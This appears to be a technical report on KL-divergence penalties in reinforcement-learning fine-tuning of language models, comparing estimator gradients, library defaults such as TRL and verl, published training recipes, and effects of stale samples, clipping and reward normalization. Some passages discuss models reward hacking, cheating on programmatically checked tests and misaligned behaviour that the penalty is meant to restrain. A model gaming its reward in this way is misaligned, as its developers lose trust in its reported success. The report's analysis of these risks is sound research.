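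Liu and colleagues used a far stronger penalty, β = 0.5, and trained strictly on-policy, using each batch of 256 answers for a single update. On the 1.5B model, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, with steadier rewards and slightly higher entropy. The gap was wider on the 7B model. Training with k3 sometimes produced higher rewards in the first half of the run, but the rewards fluctuated more and the answers were shorter and more variable in length.

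They conclude that k2 is the better regularizer, and as a claim about staying near the reference this is fair. They mention no repeated runs with other random seeds, though, and their benchmark results don't favour k2. The table gives average scores, in percent, on mathematics and on general reasoning:

| Penalty | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
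| Before training | 16.0 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| None | 31.3 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in loss | 30.9 | 25.3 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in loss | 24.0 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in loss | 24.1 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

k3 is ahead of k2 in every column, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Those margins are tiny beside the cost of having a working penalty at all, which is 7 to 12 points in mathematics and 20 to 30 in general reasoning. At this β, the choice between k2 and k3 mattered much less than the choice of β itself.

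The general scores need careful interpretation. ARC-Challenge, one of the general benchmarks, consists of science questions that mostly offer four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 3.5% and the 7B model 18.2%, so they must often have failed to produce an answer that the grader could read. Training without a penalty seems to have fixed much of this problem, and a strong penalty preserved it along with the rest of the original model's behavior.

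### The case for k1 in the reward

Shah and colleagues present the strongest experimental case for the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, with k1 in the reward in some runs and k3 in the loss in others. Training was stable with both. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology, averaging over 32 sampled answers to each question. The models trained with k1 in the reward scored higher on every task. The table shows their average gain relative to the score with k3 in the loss. The Qwen figures are for β = 0.05.

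| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 19% could mean a rise from 40% to 47.6%. The benefit appears mainly outside the training subject for Qwen, but mainly inside it for Llama. The idea that a correct anchor protects untrained skills therefore fits only the Qwen results. The science sets are also small, with about 350 questions in total.

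The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the two forms also differ in whether they work on whole answers or single tokens, and they can differ in strength at the same β. Accuracy fell as β rose under both forms, so whichever penalty was weaker in practice would have had an advantage.

To find the cause, Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy at several points in Qwen's training. The model with k3 in the loss had the lower forward KL, and the one with k1 in the reward had the lower entropy. They write that these observations "do not directly explain the performance differences" and leave the question open.

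A difference in entropy might explain part of the gap. The test answers were sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Suppose two models both rank the correct answer first, but one gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.7. The second will score higher on average. Reverse KL removes probability from losing answers more thoroughly than forward KL, so it could raise accuracy without changing which answer the model ranks first. Scoring only each model's most likely answer would test this.

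They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B on a code task, in which the model has to predict a program's output from its input, or the input from the output, without running it. They used 15,000 generated problems and β = 0.1. k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance, but the run with no penalty did best. This limits how far the mathematics results can guide the choice of penalty, because where any penalty lowers accuracy, the most accurate form may just be the one that restrains the model least.

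### A result in favour of forward KL

Zhang and Ba found the reverse of this ranking in 2026. Their search experiment compared forward and reverse KL with most of the sampling noise removed from both, and it computed both token by token. It therefore isolates direction better than the comparison between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. The averages below separate questions that need one fact from "multi-hop" questions, which require the model to combine several:

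| Penalty | General questions | Multi-hop questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| k3 in loss | 51.2% | 22.5% | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL, correct gradient | 52.5% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, gradient error kept | 52.9% | 34.7% | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL, correct gradient | 52.8% | 34.5% | 42.3% |

The direction of the KL penalty hardly mattered on general questions, but forward KL led by about ten points on multi-hop questions. Reverse KL caught up only when Zhang and Ba deliberately kept the gradient error described earlier, which moves probability from the most likely tokens to the unlikely ones. With that error, reverse KL scored six points higher overall than with the correct gradient, though the penalty's value was correct in both versions.

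They attribute this to entropy. Forward KL kept the policy more varied for most of training, and the gradient error has a similar effect. Answering a multi-hop question requires several searches in sequence, and a policy that settles early on one habit may never learn to do this. If some runs learned to chain searches and others didn't, a slight difference in exploration could produce a large difference in score, and repeated runs would be especially valuable.

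Zhang and Ba's recommendations conflict with those of Shah and colleagues, but their results are easier to reconcile. In both studies, entropy was lower with the reverse-KL penalty. Lower entropy may have helped a model that could already solve many of the MATH problems and hurt a small base model that had to discover a new way of working. In Liu and colleagues' runs, k2 gave slightly higher entropy than k3, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. But their penalty was so strong that it probably mainly held the model at its starting entropy, and k2 held it more tightly.

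The anchor in the search experiment was a moving average of the policy's own weights, not a frozen model. In the setting that Zhang and Ba recommend, the anchor moves 1% of the way to the current policy every ten steps, so it trails by roughly 1,000 steps. As with the periodic resets described earlier, the penalty therefore no longer measures distance from the original model. The ablations in the main text vary the speed of the average and the number of exact tokens, but not the penalty weight β, so reverse KL might have done better with a different β.

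Zhang and Ba support their preference for token-level penalties by citing WARP, an existing method with a moving anchor and a sequence-level KL. WARP averaged 10.6% on the same questions, against 31.2% for plain GRPO. This result contradicts both the distillation result of Tang and Munos and the success of k1 in the reward on MATH. WARP is a complete method, so the level of the KL may not be the only difference in the comparison. The disagreement may also reflect different goals, because the gradient that best reduces divergence needn't be the best at earning reward.

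### Accuracy and the anchor's purpose

Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy, reward or distance from the reference model, and none measures reward hacking, refusals of dangerous requests or misaligned behaviour. Shah and colleagues' college science questions and Liu and colleagues' general benchmarks come closest to testing whether a model keeps abilities that the reward does not measure.

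The tasks also give the penalty little chance to be useful. A program checks the answer to a MATH problem against a known solution, so a model has few ways to earn the reward except by solving the problem. With so few exploits to prevent, the penalty's drawbacks show up in the results but its benefit does not. Good results without a penalty are therefore weak evidence about training with a flawed reward model or with tests that a program can cheat. Even on checkable tasks, removing the penalty does not always help, since Zhang and Ba found that full fine-tuning collapsed unless they kept a small KL penalty.

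Golechha and colleagues measured cheating and misalignment, but they varied β and always kept the penalty in the loss. Running their programming tasks once with k1 in the reward and once with k3 in the loss would test whether forward KL is weaker at preventing rare exploits. The loophole would have to be rare enough under the reference model for the two penalties to differ, but common enough for the policy to find it during training.

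## How common the mismatch is in libraries and published training recipes

Open training libraries now tend to leave the KL penalty off by default, but a user who turns it on for GRPO usually gets k3 in the loss. This was true of TRL and verl, two of the best-known libraries, in mid-2026. Of eight prominent published recipes from 2022 to 2025, two used k3 in the loss, three used a form whose gradient matches the reverse KL at each token, and three had no KL penalty.

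These counts are original to this report, because nobody seems to have published a census. The closest is an appendix by Shah and colleagues, which gives the settings for k1 in the reward in three libraries and comments on a fourth. The counts cover prominent libraries and recipes, not a random sample, and leave out some well-known libraries, including slime and NeMo-RL.

A library can offer a form of the penalty without making it the default, and even the default may not have been used to train any published model. Whether one counts code or trained models therefore affects how common the mismatch appears. Tang and Munos list the 2025 paper *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* among those that borrowed GRPO's loss design in their pseudocode or code, while Hugging Face cites it as an example of training without a KL term. Both can be right, since code may contain a penalty that the researchers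 gave a weight of zero. The paper would count as a case of the mismatch in a search of code for k3, but not in a survey of trained models.

### How a measurement became a loss

The KL penalty was originally part of the reward. Shah and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by Jaques and others, which used it to keep a sequence model from forgetting what it had learned from data. Ziegler and others applied the idea in 2019 to language models trained on human preferences. Liu and colleagues credit the later practice mainly to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which multiplied the score function by the log-ratio, the correct coefficient, without formal justification.

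In 2024, the DeepSeekMath paper moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss and replaced k1 with k3. Its stated reason for moving the penalty was to keep the advantage calculation simple, which is a sensible aim in GRPO because a KL deduction would alter the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper cited Schulman's note for the choice of k3 and called k3 an "unbiased estimator".

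Making only one of the two changes would have been worse than making both. Moving k1 into the loss would have left a penalty with an average gradient of zero, and putting k3 in the reward would have produced the form that made Shah and colleagues' models collapse. Together, the changes produced a penalty that at least pulls the policy towards the reference. The stated reasons for the changes don't predict this, because neither concerns the gradient of k3.

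The same reasoning appears in later work. Yao and colleagues say that k3 is the most common estimator because its value is unbiased and never negative, but these properties describe the estimator's value, not its gradient. Hugging Face's GRPO guide introduces k3 as an approximation from Schulman's note, then writes it in the loss under the symbol for the reverse KL. A reader who differentiates the equation as if that symbol were the true divergence gets a different gradient from the one the code computes.

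Option names may also have steered users away from k2, the estimator with the correct gradient. An older GRPO guide from verl lists k2 as `mse`, for mean squared error, and k3 as `low_var_kl`, for its low variance as a measurement. The guide refers users to Schulman's note for what the options mean. Someone choosing a KL penalty by name would be unlikely to pick `mse`.

Programmers also copied code from one use to another. According to a comment in its source, verl took its KL function from TRL's PPO trainer. That trainer put the penalty in the reward, where only the function's value mattered. verl calls the function for penalties in both the reward and the loss, so its derivative now matters too.

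This reuse has made one setting risky. Shah and colleagues recommend setting the estimator to `kl` to get k1 in the reward in verl. That is correct for the reward, but verl has a separate setting for the KL loss that accepts the same word, and there it produces a penalty whose gradient averages to zero. A user who moved the penalty from the reward to the loss and kept `kl` would lose the penalty's effect on training while still getting a correct estimate of its value.

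### Library defaults

The next table shows the situation in six libraries, with the date of the evidence. A dash means that neither Shah and colleagues nor Tang and Munos state the default.

| Library | As of | KL penalty in the code | Default | Route to a correct token-level gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (GRPO) | June 2026 | k3 in loss | β = 0, no penalty | Multiply k3 by the importance ratio; off by default |
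| verl | July 2026 | Reward or loss, several estimators | KL loss off; k3 with β = 0.001 once on | k1 in reward; k2 or k3+ in loss |
| OpenRLHF | 2025–26 | Reward or loss | In reward, unless the user turns on the KL loss | k1 in reward |
| SkyRL | 2025–26 | Reward or loss | – | k1 in reward |
| Prime-RL | 2025–26 | KL loss apparently removed | No KL loss | – |
| Open Instruct | June 2025 | KL estimate in loss | – | Multiply k1 by the importance ratio, tested in January 2025 |

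Some rows have stronger evidence than others. Those for TRL and verl are based on the libraries' own code and documentation, while the others are based on the work of researchers who were writing about something else. Shah and colleagues were explaining how to get k1 in the reward, so their settings show that OpenRLHF and SkyRL offer this option, but not how many people use it. Tang and Munos say only that the problem "might impact" TRL and Open Instruct, and Open Instruct may have changed a lot since June 2025.

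TRL's GRPO trainer has no setting for a different estimator or for putting the penalty in the reward. Hugging Face's source file for the trainer, *grpo_trainer.py*, computes k3 for every token, adds β times the result to the loss, and logs the average k3 as `kl`, so the dashboard shows the same expression that the optimizer differentiates.

The correction in TRL is an option called `use_bias_correction_kl`, which comes from the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper and multiplies k3 by the importance ratio. By default, TRL uses each batch for a single update, so the ratio equals 1 and the option leaves the logged value for the batch unchanged. It still changes the gradient from forward to reverse KL, as the ratio π/[π] did in the earlier examples. Hugging Face describes the option as correcting the KL estimate, which could mislead users into thinking it does nothing in such a run, since the estimate needs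 no correction there.

In verl the KL loss is off by default, but verl's *Config Explanation* advises users to turn it on for GRPO, with k3 as the estimator and a weight of 0.001. The developers kept k3 as the standard choice for GRPO even though they comment in the source code that k1 and k3 have the right expected value but the wrong expected gradient, and that k2 has the right expected gradient.

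verl also logs a number called `actor/ppo_kl`, which has nothing to do with the reference policy. It estimates how far the policy has moved from the version that produced the current batch. The number can appear on a dashboard when a run has no penalty at all, and it can stay low while the policy drifts a long way from the reference over many batches.

Smaller libraries often repeat these choices. siiRL has the same KL settings as verl, including the comments beside them. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives a default β of 0, as in TRL, while EasyDeL uses 0.04, TRL's default until 2025. Counting each library as a separate decision would overstate how many developers had considered the question.

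The RLinf library's default penalty is k2 in the reward, according to its guide *REINFORCE++*, which describes a simplified alternative to PPO. None of the experiments tested this setup. k2 has the correct gradient in the loss, but in the reward it shares k3's defect of never being negative. In the two-answer example, with π at 0.8 and 0.2 and ref at 0.5 each, k2 deducts 0.11 from A's reward and 0.42 from B's. The average gradient is about −0.05 instead of the correct 0.222, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. If RLinf's code matches its guide, this default is worse than using k3 in the loss, because its gradient can have the wrong sign.

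### Discovery and repair

The earliest public discovery in this tally, described earlier, came in January 2025, when developers of Open Instruct noticed that their KL was higher than in a previous run. They investigated because they had that run for comparison. On its own, a run with k1 in the loss would have logged a plausible KL that rose during training, as KL usually does.

Others found the problem by working through the mathematics. Liu posted an online note with the same argument before the paper by Liu and colleagues came out, and the argument had first appeared as a discussion on the Chinese site Zhihu. The note links to an OpenRLHF pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that contains the fix. Another online note, *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF*, examines the gradients of the three estimates to determine which works best as a loss. Tang and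 Munos published their paper in June 2025, and by 2026 both TRL and verl had a correction.

verl's correction is the `k3+` option described earlier. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a copy of verl's guide, tells users how to choose it, but MaxwellJryao found that it crashed and had "never actually worked end-to-end" before the repair in April 2026.

Because of this crash, nobody could have trained a model with k3+ in an unmodified copy of verl before that date, even though the documentation offered it. Users who wanted the correct gradient could still choose k2 or put k1 in the reward. Anyone who tried k3+ would have noticed the crash, so the fact that it went unfixed until then suggests that few people had tried it.

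Bug reports are a poor guide to how common the mismatch is, because they favour visible failures such as crashes. A run whose penalty has the wrong gradient can still finish, often with a good score, so its user has no reason to file a report. By July 2026 the problem was familiar enough for *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) to include KL-estimator traps in a catalogue of training failures, but their inclusion doesn't show how often they occur.

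TRL and verl both added a correct option but kept the old behaviour as the default. This prevents existing users' results from changing after an update, but it also means that users get the correct penalty only if they know about the problem and turn the option on.

### Published recipes

A recipe is better evidence than a library about how a real model was trained, though papers often describe their recipes briefly. The table's entries for InstructGPT, DeepSeekMath, DeepSeek-R1, ProRL and DAPO are based on Liu and colleagues, and the rest are based on Hugging Face.

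| Recipe | Year | KL penalty | Matches reverse KL at each token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | k1 in reward | Yes |
| DeepSeekMath | 2024 | k3 in loss | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | k3 in loss | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | None | – |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 2025 | None | – |
| DAPO | 2025 | None | – |
| ProRL | 2025 | k2 in loss | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | k3 times the importance ratio, in loss | Yes, with fresh samples |

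Two of the eight recipes have the mismatch, and both come from DeepSeek, which later corrected the formula. That share understates their influence, because DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, which a great many researchers, including safety researchers, have since used through TRL or verl. Golechha and colleagues also had the KL penalty in the loss in their 2026 experiments on reward hacking, described in the first section.

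How much the mismatch matters depends partly on the size of the penalty. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001, according to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests the same value for reproducing the reasoning stage of its training. The suggested settings don't include the KL correction, so people who use them get k3 in the loss. At the same β, Tang and Munos found little difference between k3 and the correct gradient in a short run on mathematics. The mismatch may therefore be present in many short GRPO runs but have little effect, because the penalty is so weak.

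ProRL is the clearest example of a published recipe whose loss gives the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues, who advocate k2, cite ProRL as evidence that a KL penalty helps keep long training stable. But ProRL also periodically resets the reference model, so its penalty doesn't hold the final model close to the original.

Readers often can't tell which form of the penalty a team used from the stated objective, since a paper may print the symbol for the reverse KL and leave out the estimator. Even with the code, they need the library version and the settings of the actual run, because one line in a configuration file can change the penalty's estimator, placement or coefficient. A released model's weights don't contain this information.

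Outsiders have none of these documents for closed laboratories, so any estimate of how common the mismatch is in those laboratories' models would be a guess. Some of their staff do know about the problem. Tang and Munos did their work at Meta, though the projects they name are open and their paper does not describe what Meta's own training code did.

### Dropping the penalty

The most common way to avoid the wrong gradient has been to train without a KL penalty. TRL's default β was still 0.04 in May 2025, according to a reply in *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, but was zero by June 2026. Hugging Face explains the current default by citing studies, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, that found the KL term inessential for GRPO. Shah and colleagues add that the DAPO team dropped the KL penalty to save memory and let the model explore more freely. Without the penalty, the program doesn't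 have to store a reference copy of the model, which takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each, or run that copy on every answer.

None of these reasons concerns gradients, so the trend doesn't show that developers noticed the mismatch and dropped the KL penalty because of it. Some of the evidence against the KL term may even have come from runs that used the faulty form. A study that finds no benefit from k3 in the loss compared with no penalty doesn't show whether a correct reverse-KL penalty would have helped. Shah and colleagues' results for code reasoning, where the run with no penalty did best, suggest that it wouldn't always help.

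Developers who set β to zero know that nothing in the loss ties the model to the original, whereas those who put k1 in the loss may believe they have a working anchor when they don't. TRL's trainer logs the KL only when β is above zero, so developers who keep its default of zero lose the usual record of how far the model has drifted, unless they measure it separately.

It is unclear how far the trend toward dropping the KL penalty has gone by 2026. Golechha and colleagues report that most open frontier pipelines keep a KL term. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, reasoning models often dropped the penalty before they began to use tools, and regularization is now returning with tool use. This newer regularization limits drift from the policy that generated the samples, not from a frozen reference. The two accounts may partly describe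 the same practice, since a KL term can measure distance from either policy.

TRL implements a method from the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper that uses a KL estimate without differentiating it. For each answer with a negative advantage, the code averages the log-ratio between the policy that wrote the answer and the current policy. If the average is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the code leaves that answer out of the policy part of the loss. The code uses the estimate only to choose which answers to keep, so here it makes sense to pick an estimator that measures KL accurately.

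## Whether a corrected formula holds up in real training loops

The repairs described so far assume that the current policy generates the answers. In most real runs, a slightly older policy generates them, running in different software from the training code. An importance ratio in the right place restores the reverse-KL gradient at each token, but clipping, reward normalization and the optimizer can still change the penalty's strength or switch it off.

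### Where stale samples come from

A model writes an answer one token at a time but can score a finished answer in a single pass, so generation takes up much of a training run. Developers therefore try to make several updates from each batch. Yao and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 256 prompts, split the batch into four parts and made one update on each. Before the last update, the policy had already changed three times since it wrote the answers.

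In asynchronous training, some processors generate answers while others train the model, so neither group waits for the other. An answer can therefore be many updates old by the time the trainer uses it.

Write μ for the policy that produced the samples, and ρ = π/μ for the importance ratio. Weighting each answer by ρ turns an average over μ's answers into an average over π's:

E_μ[ρ · f] = Σ μ · (π/μ) · f = E_π[f]

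This works only if μ can produce every answer that π can. Some programs break that condition by sampling only from the most likely tokens. In the earlier example with π at 0.99 and 0.01, B supplies nearly all of the average gradient of k3 in the loss. If the sampler leaves B out, no weight can recover that gradient. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers recorded which tokens the sampler had excluded and left out the same ones when computing π during training, so both policies chose from the same set.

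### Which losses survive stale samples

Since μ is fixed, the derivative of ρ is ρ · ∇log π. Write stop(ρ) for a copy of ρ that the software treats as a constant. With r = ref/π as before, the product rule gives

∇(ρ · k1) = ρ · (k1 + 1) · ∇log π

∇(stop(ρ) · k2) = ρ · k1 · ∇log π

∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · (k3 + 1 − r) · ∇log π = ρ · k1 · ∇log π

∇(ρ · k2) = ρ · (k2 + k1) · ∇log π

The first three all equal E_π[k1 · ∇log π], the reverse-KL gradient, when averaged over μ's answers. As with fresh samples, the extra 1 in the first adds only noise, and ρ · k2 instead gives the gradient of the average of k2.

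The table uses the earlier example, where π gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 and ref gives each 0.5, but the answers now come from an older policy that gave A 0.7 and B 0.3. The true KL is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.222.

| Loss | Average value | Average gradient | What the gradient belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.054 | −0.100 | Minus KL(μ‖π) |
| k2 | 0.203 | 0.286 | k2 averaged over old answers |
| k3 | 0.242 | 0.413 | k3 averaged over old answers |
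| ρ · k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | Reverse KL |
| stop(ρ) · k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | Reverse KL |
| ρ · k3 | 0.193 | 0.222 | Reverse KL |
| ρ · k2 | 0.172 | 0.172 | Average of k2 |
| stop(ρ) · k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | Forward KL |

Without a weight, k1 is no longer harmless on average. It pushes the policy away from the one that generated the answers, whatever the reference is, which here also means away from ref. The Sudoku run with k1 in the loss probably collapsed partly for this reason. Unweighted k2 and k3 still pull toward the reference, but with the wrong strength. The logged values are also wrong. k1 and k3 agree on average when the samples are fresh, but here they give 0.054 and 0.242.

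A stop-gradient on ρ is necessary for k2 but wrong for k1 and k3. Detaching ρ in ρ · k3 leaves the logged value correct but turns the gradient back into that of the forward KL. Detaching it in ρ · k1 makes the average gradient zero. A programmer who knows that PPO implementations often detach their correction weights could easily make this mistake.

### The DeepSeek-V3.2 correction

DeepSeek's developers chose ρ · k3 for V3.2 and kept it in the loss. They were worried about tokens that the current policy makes much less likely than the reference does. The gradient of plain k3 raises the probability of such tokens with a weight that has no upper bound, and the developers argue that the resulting noise accumulates over updates, lowers the quality of later samples and destabilizes training.

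A token's probability might fall from 0.1 under the old policy to 0.001 under the current one, with the reference still at 0.1. Plain k3 gives this token a coefficient of 1 − 100 = −99, while the corrected formula gives 0.01 × log 0.01, or about −0.046. The corrected coefficient is so small because reverse KL averages over the current policy's outputs, which rarely include this token. This makes training steadier, but the penalty does little to restore behaviour that the policy has almost stopped producing.

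Correcting the formula doesn't determine how large β should be. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could work better.

### Token ratios and whole-answer ratios

DeepSeek's ρ is a ratio for one token, given the text before it. It corrects for how likely the policy is to choose that token there, but not for how likely the policy is to write the preceding text.

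In the earlier two-token example, the whole answer has a KL of 0.193 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.593, where 0.2 is the probability that the current policy writes B and 2 is the KL at the token after it. If the samples come from the older policy, which wrote B 30% of the time, token-level ratios correct the first term but leave the second term at 0.3 × 2, so the estimate is 0.793.

An exact correction for a token multiplies its ratio by the ratios of all the tokens before it. Shah and colleagues warn that these products have high variance in long answers. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single token's ratio then has a variance of 0.0025, but the ratio for a 1,000-token answer has a variance of about 11, and for a 4,000-token answer about 22,000, so a few answers would dominate every batch.

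Shah and colleagues report that, in practice, programs apply token-level ratios to a penalty in the reward but no ratios to a penalty in the loss, as in GRPO. None of the forms they tested gives an unbiased gradient of the whole-answer KL once the samples are stale.

### How clipping can switch off the penalty

A penalty in the reward gets its importance ratio from PPO automatically, which Liu and colleagues count as an advantage of that placement. But it also gets PPO's clipping. The program computes one combined advantage,

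A = reward part − β · k1

and applies the clipping rule to A as a whole. When the rule sets a token's gradient to zero, the penalty disappears along with the reward.

For example, suppose a token in a correct answer has a reward part of 1.3 and a KL deduction of 0.1, so that A is 1.2. Earlier updates on the same batch have raised its ratio to 1.25, above the usual limit of 1.2. Clipping then removes the token's gradient, including the penalty's downward pull, whereas a separate penalty in the loss would continue to pull. If the deduction were larger than the reward part, A would be negative and the token would keep its full gradient, so at the upper limit clipping removes the penalty only when the reward outweighs it. The penalty returns with the next batch, when ratios start near 1 again, but it keeps being lost on the tokens whose probabilities change fastest.

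Liu and colleagues also propose clipping the reward and the penalty separately, but their formula, as printed, clips the penalty on the wrong side. It subtracts the smaller of ρ · k and clip(ρ) · k from the objective, where k is the penalty's coefficient. For an overused token, k is positive, so the smaller value becomes constant once ρ rises above the clipping band. The penalty's gradient therefore vanishes just as the policy moves further from the reference. Taking the larger value instead would fix this.

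They also suggest computing the ratio for the whole answer before clipping, because clipping each token can be too conservative. Under the assumptions above, only about 8% of 1,000-token answers would have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Whole-answer clipping would discard much of the batch unless the samples came from a much more recent version of the model or the program adjusted the ratio for length.

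### Asynchronous training runs

Shah and colleagues tested four forms of the penalty under heavy staleness. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. A higher level lets generation lag further behind the trainer. Each run lasted up to 350 steps, with 16 answers per prompt and β = 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10.

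| Form of the penalty | Both models |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in loss | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Unstable |
| k3 in loss | Stable |
| k1 in reward | Stable |

On MATH, the model with k1 in the reward then scored higher than the one with k3 in the loss on every test, as it had in the runs with fresh samples.

These runs give the best evidence that a KL penalty is useful in its own right, since training without one was unstable. They are weaker evidence about the damage the two faulty forms do, because a penalty that did nothing would also have ended in instability. With fresh samples, the runs with no penalty were stable, so the faulty penalties must have caused the trouble there.

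Stability evidently didn't require an exact gradient, because neither of the two stable forms has one when the samples are stale. A penalty that pulls roughly toward the reference was enough. The experiment didn't include ρ · k3 or stop(ρ) · k2, so we can't tell from it whether these importance-weighted losses would have done better. Shah and colleagues add that, according to earlier work by Bartoldson and others, regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

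### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even a run that uses every answer immediately isn't quite on-policy. Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where the two programs assign the highest probability to different tokens.

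In November 2026, *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reported a KL of 0.0008 per token from the distribution of an unmodified vLLM, q, which generates the samples, to the trainer's distribution, π. The KL is estimated as the average of log q − log π over the sampled tokens. The library verl logs the same quantity at every step as `rollout_corr/kl`, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). This KL does not involve the reference policy.

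The gap nevertheless affects the logged KL to the reference. If the trainer computes k1 on text that came from q, then at each token the average is

E_q[log π − log ref] = KL(q‖ref) − KL(q‖π)

The logged value is therefore lower than the text-generating policy's true KL from the reference. If the true KL is 0.005 per token, a gap of 0.0008 reduces the logged value to 0.0042. Early in a run, when the policy has barely moved, the logged average can be negative.

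A program that takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generating software has the opposite problem, because its logged KL starts at 0.0008 per token, or 0.8 for a 1,000-token answer, before training has changed any weights. By comparison, the logged KL in the forum user's GRPO run averaged 0.00054.

This is usually only a measurement error, but it affects the model if the program adjusts β automatically to keep the logged KL near a target. Such a schedule would also work badly with k1 in the loss, because raising β whenever the KL was too high would add noise but no restraint.

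The average gap hides a few very large disagreements, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a small selection of their subnetworks. A rounding difference can change the selection. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gap by the shift ε in a token's log-odds between the two programs. If the trainer gives the token a probability p, the importance ratio is

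p/q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

The same numerical disagreement changes the ratio much more for low-probability tokens. With exp(ε) = 3, the ratio is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 2.8 for one with probability 0.1.

Multiplying by the exact ratio removes the bias in each token's probability but can add a lot of noise. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact correction made their bound on the gradient's squared error more than 20 times as large as the corresponding bound without correction. They propose limiting the ratio to 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ is a constant, so that the limit is tighter for confident tokens. This introduces some bias, but it gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they trained. Average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0% when the limit was finer than the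 precision of the stored log-probabilities.

These experiments concern the reward part of the update, but a KL loss multiplied by ρ would have the same noise. If the trainer recomputes the old policy's probability for the denominator of ρ, the ratio corrects only for the updates since then. If it instead uses the probability that the generating software recorded, ρ corrects for both staleness and the difference between the two programs. DeepSeek used the recorded probabilities to decide which stale answers to leave out of the loss. For mixture-of-experts models, it also made the trainer reuse the subnetwork selections from generation, which reduces the difference between the programs at its source.

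### Reward normalization can cancel β

Putting k1 in the reward exposes it to whatever the algorithm does to rewards. Most algorithms subtract a group's average reward. Let D be an answer's total log-ratio, log π − log ref, and let n be the number of answers in the group. The average contains the answer's own D, divided by n. The other answers' D values are independent of this answer's score function, so their contributions average to zero. That leaves

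E[(D_i − mean(D)) · ∇log π(y_i)] = (1 − 1/n) · ∇KL(π‖ref)

With eight answers, subtracting the average of all of them weakens a penalty in the reward by an eighth. It weakens the rest of the reward by an eighth too, so the balance between them doesn't change, and the effect is the same as a slightly lower learning rate. A penalty in the loss keeps its full strength, so it becomes stronger relative to the reward by a factor of 8/7. Shah and colleagues avoided the shrinkage in their runs with fresh samples by subtracting the average of the other answers instead.

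Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes a much bigger problem: β can cancel, as it did in the earlier group of eight correct answers. Suppose every answer in a group has the same task reward, R. The combined rewards are R − β · D_i, their average is R − β · mean(D), and their standard deviation is β · sd(D). The advantage is

−β · (D_i − mean(D)) / (β · sd(D)) = −(D_i − mean(D)) / sd(D)

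and β has disappeared. If four correct answers have D values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 1 or 0.001. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when β · sd(D) is comparably tiny.)

If two of the four answers are wrong and β is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the penalty changes the advantage of the answer with D = 8 by only 0.006. The same deduction is more than 200 times stronger when all the answers are correct. Groups with only correct answers become more common as the model improves. At 90% accuracy, they make up about 43% of groups of eight independent answers, so the penalty can dominate training when a model has nearly mastered its task.

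Yao and colleagues found that GRPO with the KL in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they trained (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found k1 in the reward stable. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the two algorithms Shah and colleagues used do not. One subtracts the average reward of the other answers, and the other is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the division. Normalization is the most likely explanation for the disagreement, although the experiments also differed in answer length and models.

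Liu and colleagues recommend combining the reward and the penalty before normalizing, because this preserves the balance set by β. That is true within a single prompt, but across prompts it gives the penalty far more weight wherever all the answers receive the same reward. In GRPO, it is safer to normalize the task reward before subtracting the penalty, as Yao and colleagues do.

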